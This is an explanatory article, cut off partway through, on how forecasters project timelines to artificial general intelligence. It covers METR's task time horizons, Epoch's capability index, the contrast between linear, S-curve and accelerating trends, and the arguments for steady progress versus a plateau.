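# Linear and S-curve timelines to artificial general intelligence, and what a plateau followed by acceleration would require

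## What the forecasts measure, and what "linear" and "S-shaped" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches skilled people at most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, governments have begun to plan for it, and researchers have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive. These predictions are called timelines.

A timeline to AGI requires a definition of AGI, a measure of how far present systems are from it, and an assumption about how fast the gap will close. Forecasters disagree most sharply about the speed. Some extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line. Some expect an S-curve, in which capability climbs steeply, slows and then flattens, perhaps before it reaches AGI. Others expect a plateau followed by faster progress than before. No single paper seems to have introduced this contrast, which appears wherever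 people extrapolate graphs of AI progress. Much of the disagreement is about how AI will develop, but some of it arises because people use different thresholds for AGI or plot the same progress on different scales.

### Which AGI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI and related terms. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked and revised it. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, without specifying how much "most" is. A stricter definition requires AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Transformative AI" is defined by an effect on society as large as that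 of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by comparison with people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten areas of human cognition, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The choice of threshold can move the date by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labour", a gap of 69 years. It is hard to say how much of the gap reflects a real difference between the thresholds, partly because Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence both as machines that outperform people at every task and as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person. If the "every task" version is right, the gap looks barely coherent, since a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues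 attribute some of the gap to deployment, since employers have to adopt the machines after someone builds them, and some to how the questions were worded.

Forecasting platforms ask about narrower and easier targets for AGI. A site such as Metaculus, where thousands of people post predictions and the site scores them, needs questions that can eventually be settled. Its median forecast stood at about 2033 in early 2026. Part of the gap between that date and 2047 comes from the easier target rather than from disagreement over the pace of AI.

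Forecasters may also be dating different events. A capability can exist inside one company long before it spreads through the economy, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across the sector, though software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. "Matches skilled people at most cognitive work" is a capability threshold, so its date is when such a system first exists.

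### From task times to a time horizon

The most widely used measure in recent timelines is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit research group. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring what an AI system can do in human working time. A system's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

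METR starts from a collection of tasks that a computer can mark. Kwa and colleagues used 170. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five research-engineering problems, and 66 small software actions that take a person less than a minute. Picking the shell script out of four file names, one of the small actions, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run about 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

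METR then times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that METR had no usable timing for 29% of the current tasks and used an expert's value instead. The professionals also start each task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a new hire, and possibly much less for someone who knows the project.

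AI agents (a language model plus software that lets it use tools) attempt the same tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic regression to the results, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds. Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

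With natural logarithms, the formula means that the odds of success are (h/t) raised to the power β. An agent with a 50% horizon of h = 2 hours and β = 1 has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, a 67% chance of success. Its odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found real 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so a forecast that gives a horizon without its success rate is of little use.

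METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time, which was about seven months over 2019 to early 2025 in the original paper and shorter in later estimates.

People often misread the horizon. It refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can run before it breaks down, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had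 mixed results on the rest.

The larger caveat for AGI is that METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The 2026 suite also has too few long tasks, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the suite's successor in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

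### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure that forecasters lean on comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. A single benchmark (a fixed test for AI models) is useful for only a year or two: early models score near zero, later ones near 100%, and the scores then carry little information. Epoch's answer, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, is to stitch many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the fit looks for the values that best reproduce the whole table of results under the rule

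score = σ(α(C − D))

A model that scores 88% on a benchmark with α = 1 is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. The scale's zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary. Epoch, which uses each model's best score on each benchmark, sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) records. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 was at 2.7. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and even those depend on the choice of σ.

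Epoch's equation is nearly the same as METR's. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time, while Epoch estimates it by fitting, so the logarithm of METR's horizon corresponds to Epoch's C. Because Epoch doesn't tie difficulty to human hours, it can combine tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and writing, but the resulting number means nothing to an outsider.

### Straight on one scale, curved on another

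The ECI of the best models has risen roughly linearly, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. The two graphs show much the same progress, though people cite the first as reassuring and the second as alarming. The ECI corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant yearly gain in ECI means a constant doubling time for the horizon.

An invented series shows the effect. Its horizon begins at one hour and doubles every six months.

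| Months from start | Horizon in hours | Hours gained in six months | Logarithm (base 2) of the horizon | Gain in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| 36 | 64 | 32 | 6 | 1 |

This series curves steeply upward when plotted in hours and forms a straight line when plotted in logarithms. If the goal is a horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, the series reaches it after about 44 months. At month 22 the horizon is 13 hours, which is 8% of the way to the goal in hours but half of the way in logarithms and in calendar time.

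Whether progress is slowing down can depend on the scale. If the doubling time in the table lengthens from six months to twelve after month 24, the pace on the logarithmic scale halves. But the number of hours added per year rises, from 12 in the year before the change (4 to 16) to 16 in the year after (16 to 32). One forecaster can call this a slowdown and another an acceleration without either making an arithmetic mistake.

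For that reason, a "linear" timeline in this debate almost always means a straight line in ECI or in the logarithm of the time horizon. Hardly anybody forecasts a straight line in the time horizon itself, measured in hours, which would be very pessimistic. A plateau means that ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon rises far more slowly than it used to.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nothing settles whether the logarithm is the right scale. To say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, one needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmarks rank models reliably but measure the distances between them much less reliably. Hours look like a poor choice of scale. If capability grew in proportion to the horizon, Lewis observes, the step from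 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks apart, would exceed all the progress in AI before it. The evenness of the ECI scale also rests on an assumption, that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic shape.

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's version of that assumption. METR's regression assumes that multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation to curve, it was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a 20-minute task is hardly harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. They do not dispute the exponential growth, which is not a product of the regression because the regression does not use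 release dates. Their own estimates of each system's underlying ability, suitably rescaled, also gave almost the same graph as METR's. But they question extrapolating the trend, because they see no reason why the same relation should hold for tasks that take weeks or months. If difficulty rose more slowly or more quickly with length for those tasks, the straight trend line would bend even if the pace of AI research stayed the same.

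That leaves the logarithm of the horizon and the ECI as the best available measures, though equal steps on either may not represent equal gains in capability. Small changes in slope are therefore probably not worth arguing about, although large ones are.

### Three curves

Once the scale is fixed, three formulas cover most of the debate. In each, y is the measure of capability and t is time.

A straight line is y = a + bt. Every year adds the same amount, b.

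An exponential is y = y0 × 2^(t/d), where y0 is the starting value and d is the doubling time. y grows by the same factor every year. Taking logarithms gives log2 y = log2 y0 + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d, as the table above shows.

A logistic curve, the usual S-curve, is

y = L/(1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and t0 is the date of the midpoint. At any moment y grows at the rate k × y × (1 − y/L). While y is small compared with L, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/k. As y rises, the factor shrinks and growth falls behind the exponential. The curve is steepest at t0, its inflection point, where y is half of L. After that, each year adds less than the year before, and the curve eventually becomes almost flat just below L. With k = 1 per year, y takes about 4.4 years to climb from 10% to 90%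 of the ceiling.

On a logarithmic plot, an S-curve in hours looks like a straight line for most of its rise, so the slowdown becomes visible late. At the inflection point, only one doubling remains before the ceiling. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its data because, with only the left-hand part of the S available, tiny changes in the data would produce almost any estimate of the ceiling.

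An S-curve is not in itself a forecast that AGI will fail to arrive. That depends on where the ceiling lies. If the threshold is T, and T is below L, the curve crosses it at

t = t0 + (1/k) × ln(T/(L − T))

If T is 100 and k is 1 per year, a ceiling of 200 puts the crossing exactly at the inflection point, when progress is fastest, and nobody would notice a plateau until afterwards. A ceiling of 110 puts the crossing 2.3 years after the inflection point, and a ceiling of 101 puts it 4.6 years after. If the ceiling is 100 or less, the crossing never happens. The definition of AGI matters more on an S-curve than on a straight line, because near the top of an S-curve a slightly higher threshold can delay the crossing by years or prevent it altogether, while on a straight line it adds only a little time.

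A single logistic curve cannot describe a plateau followed by acceleration, because once it flattens it stays flat. The simplest formula for this shape is a sum of two logistic curves, where the second has its own L, k and t0 and rises after the first has flattened. Anyone who forecasts this shape should explain what would start the second curve, and when.

### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

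The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up four scenarios for AI in 2030 that follow similar shapes, and it judges all four plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations back by nominating experts, includes these scenarios.

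If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, much as they could in 2025. They still make things up, need people to supply context and check the results, and cannot reliably learn new skills or stay coherent through long, complicated work. Progress might stall because larger training runs stop producing better systems, or because investors withdraw. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which followed an S-curve, climbing from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots.

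With slower progress, AI systems become useful assistants that can use a computer and the web for people, remember what is relevant and correct their own errors over longer tasks, but still cannot robustly learn new skills. Antibiotic discovery followed a similar pattern, moving quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowing as fewer easy finds remained. This corresponds to the part of an S-curve just past its inflection point.

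If progress continues at its recent pace, the OECD expects AI systems to become something like expert collaborators. They would complete many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month, with people giving high-level direction, and would learn on the job to some extent. Such steady progress would parallel Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on a chip about every two years over five decades, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

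AI systems become the equal of human remote workers only if progress accelerates. In that case, they would match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, pursue broad goals and revise them when circumstances change, and learn new skills while in use, though robots would mostly still lag behind people in physical work. According to the OECD, this would require continued exponential gains, significant algorithmic breakthroughs, and growing help from AI in developing AI. The precedent is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020, so its curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

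Of the OECD's four scenarios, only acceleration clearly reaches AGI by 2030. Systems that complete month-long tasks under human direction come close, and might qualify under a generous reading of "most cognitive work", but the OECD places them a step below human-level work. So a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 from steady progress alone has to believe either that the threshold is lower than the OECD's or that steady progress will be faster than the OECD assumes. None of the scenarios includes a plateau of a few years followed by acceleration, because in each one progress follows a single pattern from 2025 to the end of the decade.

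## The case for steady progress

Forecasters who expect steady progress don't need a theory of intelligence. They argue that the logarithm of the time horizon has risen in a nearly straight line since 2019, and kept rising when METR changed its tasks and software. Nobody has shown why the trend should stop next year rather than in ten years. On this view, people who expect a bend should explain what will cause it and when, and until they do, the best forecast extends the line.

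### METR's doubling times

The trend line begins in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, the horizon had reached 110 minutes, an increase of between 11 and 12 doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days to this period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The time horizon at an 80% success rate doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affects the doubling time.

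Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend came from their choice of tasks. Growth was exponential in every check, though the rate varied a good deal. When they left out the shortest tasks and used only models from 2023 to 2025, growth was about 20% faster but broadly agreed with the longer series. They also scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. Some of that speed is probably spurious, because the time estimates for the easiest repairs seem too low, which makes the older models look weaker than they were.

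In January 2026 METR repeated the exercise with its larger set of tasks and new testing software. By then, adding newer models to the old series had lowered the long-run figure from 207 days to 196.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

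The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old scores in both fits, and those early points strongly affect the slope of a long trend line. The other two rows are a better test, and the change of tasks affected them. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

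Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). The writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, reports a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, based on a set of 26 models that runs to April 2026. That is within two days of the January figure, although METR had since added several models and, according to its measurements page, corrected a mistake in its regression. This is probably the best evidence that the trend since 2023 is steady. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

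### The change of slope in 2024

The doubling time is 207 days when measured over six years but 89 days when measured since 2024, which is hard to call steady. The ECI shows the same change. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and a later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year. The change was abrupt. In Epoch's table of scores, the best score rose by 6.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, then by nearly 18 more in the less than 15 months to GPT-5 in August 2025. The early scores are rough, though, and Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133.

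Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from a coding test called WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch fitted each curve to earlier models and checked how well it predicted the results of models released in the following six months.

For the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration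 may not extend to most office work.

A defender of the steady view can accept all this and describe progress as two straight lines, the second beginning in 2024. That is a fair description of the data, but it weakens the original argument. The record behind the forecast shrinks from seven years to about two and a half. And a forecaster who had extended the first line in early 2024, by the same reasoning, would have predicted much slower progress than occurred. Epoch also found that several curves that keep getting steeper predict individual measures about as well as the two lines do, so the data do not rule out continued acceleration.

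The change of slope might also be partly an illusion. Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain why it appears in both the ECI and the time horizon. For the horizon, one candidate is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that longer tasks are hardly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) to about 60 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). It doubled about every 80 days, and most of that rise was within this range. Over the next nine months it reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days. This range may therefore have exaggerated the speed-up, but growth beyond it was still much faster than one doubling every 207 days. Each horizon could be off by a factor of about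 two, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A second change of slope may have begun in late 2025. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic examining unpublished data. It estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The change is less clear from public models alone. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without the unreleased models, one could argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. The estimate has already changed the views of some of the people who rely most on METR's trend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they had not expected AI to be speeding up its own development so much by now. They forecast that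 AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

### Todd's four drivers

Extrapolating a trend is more convincing if one can identify its causes. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that four things drive AI progress and that all four would continue to do so through 2028.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers have improved it mainly by using more computing power and data. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Test-time compute is the computing power spent when someone uses the finished model. A model that can write thousands of words of working before it answers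 solves problems it would otherwise get wrong. Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent, keeping notes and working through a long job in steps.

The drivers differ enough that one can weaken while another strengthens, so overall progress might be fairly smooth even if no single driver improves smoothly. The events of 2024 roughly fit this picture, since reasoning models came from heavier use of reinforcement learning and test-time compute. They also show that progress can speed up when a new driver takes over, and it can presumably slow if none arrives in time. At least three of the four drivers also need more and more computing power, so Todd's case depends on whether the supply can keep growing.

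### Who was too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, though not by much. What they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd's comparisons include the following.

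| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% at end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
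| Most forecasters | METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours at end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The mathematics result in the first row still awaits formal validation, which Todd thinks could take several years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His other forecasts were more accurate. His prediction of an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track, and he agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events running at 70 to 90% of its pace.

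Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one, so he often forecast something halfway between them. He also read percentages too literally. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb surprisingly fast.

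Todd's evidence is weaker because he chose the comparisons and scored them himself. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 found less underestimation. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were close on research engineering and fairly close on software repairs. They were less accurate on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where they were 20 percentage points too low. "Almost everyone was too slow" is therefore too strong for 2025, though the clear misses were still underestimates.

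Even if earlier forecasts were too slow, today's may not be. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, by spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the panel to which Todd gave his formal forecasts expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

Todd's record is good evidence against betting on an early slowdown, but weaker evidence for a constant rate. If progress were steady and forecasters understood the trend, they should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. A run of errors in one direction could mean that they were using the old slope, as Todd says he was, but it would also occur if progress were still accelerating.

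### Scott Alexander's default for a mysterious trend

For a forecaster who trusts neither Todd's drivers nor any other model, the blogger Scott Alexander offers a fallback in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees with people who say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but points out that we can't infer from this when it will happen. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. In early 2026 a team at Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's data, and the next model soon landed far above it.

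Alexander picked these examples because the expected bend did not come, but his essay also includes one where it did. The airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for the next generation.

For a trend whose causes are unknown, Alexander's default is Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is simple. Suppose a trend lasts D years in all, and someone comes across it at a random moment, T years after it began. The fraction of its life already over, T/D, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years only if D is less than T + t, which is the same as saying that T/D is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

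P(ends within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander starts the clock in 2019, when many people date the beginning of the era of scaling up language models. With T = 7 and t = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half when t equals T, so the median remaining life is another seven years. (The mean is infinite under this formula, because very long lives keep too much of the probability, so the seven years should not be read as an average.)

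The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander also mentions 2017, which he gives as the date of GPT-1, though OpenAI released that model in 2018. Other possible start dates are 2010, when training compute began to grow faster, and either of the recent changes in slope.

| Start of the trend | Approximate age | Chance of a change within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, faster growth in training compute | 16 years | 11% | 20% |
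| 2017, Alexander's earlier date | 9 years | 18% | 31% |
| 2019, Alexander's main date | 7 years | 22% | 36% |
| April 2024, change of slope in the ECI | 2.5 years | 44% | 62% |
| October 2025, possible second change | 1 year | 67% | 80% |

The choice between these dates depends on what counts as the same trend. Alexander describes the rule as a way to predict when a trend will change shape, and a near doubling of the slope is surely a change of shape. By that standard, the current trend began in 2024 at the earliest, and the odds that it lasts to the end of 2030 are worse than even. If only a slowdown counts as an ending, 2019 is a reasonable start and the odds are better than even. But the forecast then covers progress at the present rate or faster, which is a broader claim than steady progress.

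The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people started arguing about the limits of AI progress once AI had become impressive and very expensive. A trend that already consumes a great deal of money may be closer to its limits than its age suggests. The formula also assumes more ignorance than forecasters have, since they know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies can build them. Alexander accepts that a good model of the causes beats Lindy's law, and he asks sceptics to produce one. The rule is a reasonable answer to someone who predicts an imminent plateau without giving a reason, but it is too crude to distinguish a 20% chance from a 40% one.

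### How long the steady phase would last

On the steady view, the time left before AGI is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time:

time left = d × log2(H/h)

Here h is the present horizon, H is the horizon AGI requires, and d is the doubling time. A natural starting value for h is 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considered reliable in spring 2026. The best models may already have exceeded it, so the times below may be slightly too long. A working month is 167 hours, and the other rows are multiples of that.

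| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 129 days each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| One working year | 7.0 | 20 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 25 months | 36 months | 58 months |

These are 50% horizons. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so requiring 80% reliability adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or roughly nine to 11 months at 129 days per doubling.

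Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because a new employee starts to be useful after about that long, so a system with a one-month horizon might pick up the background of a job as a person does. They also cite an argument that an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. In 2025 they projected a one-month horizon in mid-2029 on the long trend, and possibly as early as late 2026 or 2027 on the faster one. They stressed that the projection was for software tasks, and that a one-month horizon on those is not the same as AGI.

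Opinions about the required horizon can move a forecast as much as new data on the doubling time. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for this from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time of four months. This cut, the faster doubling time and other changes moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

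By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to see the required horizon as a serious weakness of the method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Kwa and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with AGI, whose horizon could in principle be infinite, since a system that can do whatever people can do would not start to fail at any task length. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so anyone who expects AGI from steady progress has to believe that some finite horizon is enough. The table shows that raising this horizon from a month to three years adds 15 to 35 months to the forecast.

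## The case for a plateau before AGI

Forecasters who expect a plateau attribute the same rising trend to a series of separate methods, each of which improves quickly at first, then slowly, then hardly at all. Until about 2023, developers got most of their gains by pretraining larger models on more text. From September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, they got many of their gains from reasoning. On this account, the trend stayed steep because reasoning began to produce gains just as those from pretraining were slowing, and it will stay steep only if developers find another method before the gains from reasoning slow too.

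One limit on pretraining is the supply of text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will run out of high-quality, human-written public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate artificial text instead, but nobody knows how well it will substitute.

New techniques tend to improve fastest in their first years, while easy improvements remain. A single new method in its first two years would produce a slope as steep as the one since 2024, which encourages people who extend trend lines. Scott Alexander asks sceptics to name a cause for a plateau, and running out of easy improvements would be one.

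### An S-curve through METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), the Wharton paper that Alexander cites as a failed prediction, turns the argument into a model. Ge, Bastani and Bastani took METR's 50% time horizons for 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves, rather than to their logarithms, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If that is right, AI progress measured in hours had already stopped accelerating eight months before the paper came out.

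The date depends heavily on how they fitted the curve. They chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. If a curve passes at half of GPT-5's 137-minute horizon, it misses by about 69 minutes and adds about 4,700 to the total. The same proportional miss for a model with a five-minute horizon adds about 6. For GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, the curve could be wrong by a factor of ten with almost no effect on the total. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so the same proportional miss counts equally for every model.

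The curve mostly describes the eight models released over the 14 months from o1-preview onwards. Ge and colleagues observe that progress over those months was roughly linear when measured in hours. A logistic curve is nearly straight only around its inflection point, so fitting one to points that lie roughly on a line tends to put the inflection near the middle of them. The middle of this period is mid-April 2025, less than two months from the inflection date they found. The inflection may therefore reflect when the data ended as much as any change in AI progress.

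### Base ability times reasoning

Their second model is more interesting, because it contains the causal story. It treats a model's horizon h as a product:

h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

Here b is base ability, which comes from pretraining and any later training that isn't for reasoning, and r is the quality of the model's reasoning. Both depend on the release date, and r is zero for a model that doesn't reason. The constants γ1 and γ2 set the size of each contribution. Ge and colleagues multiply b by r because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. When b and r each follow an S-curve, the fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

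They support this with a theorem about a simplified case. Take k methods, each following the same S-curve but starting at evenly spaced times, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

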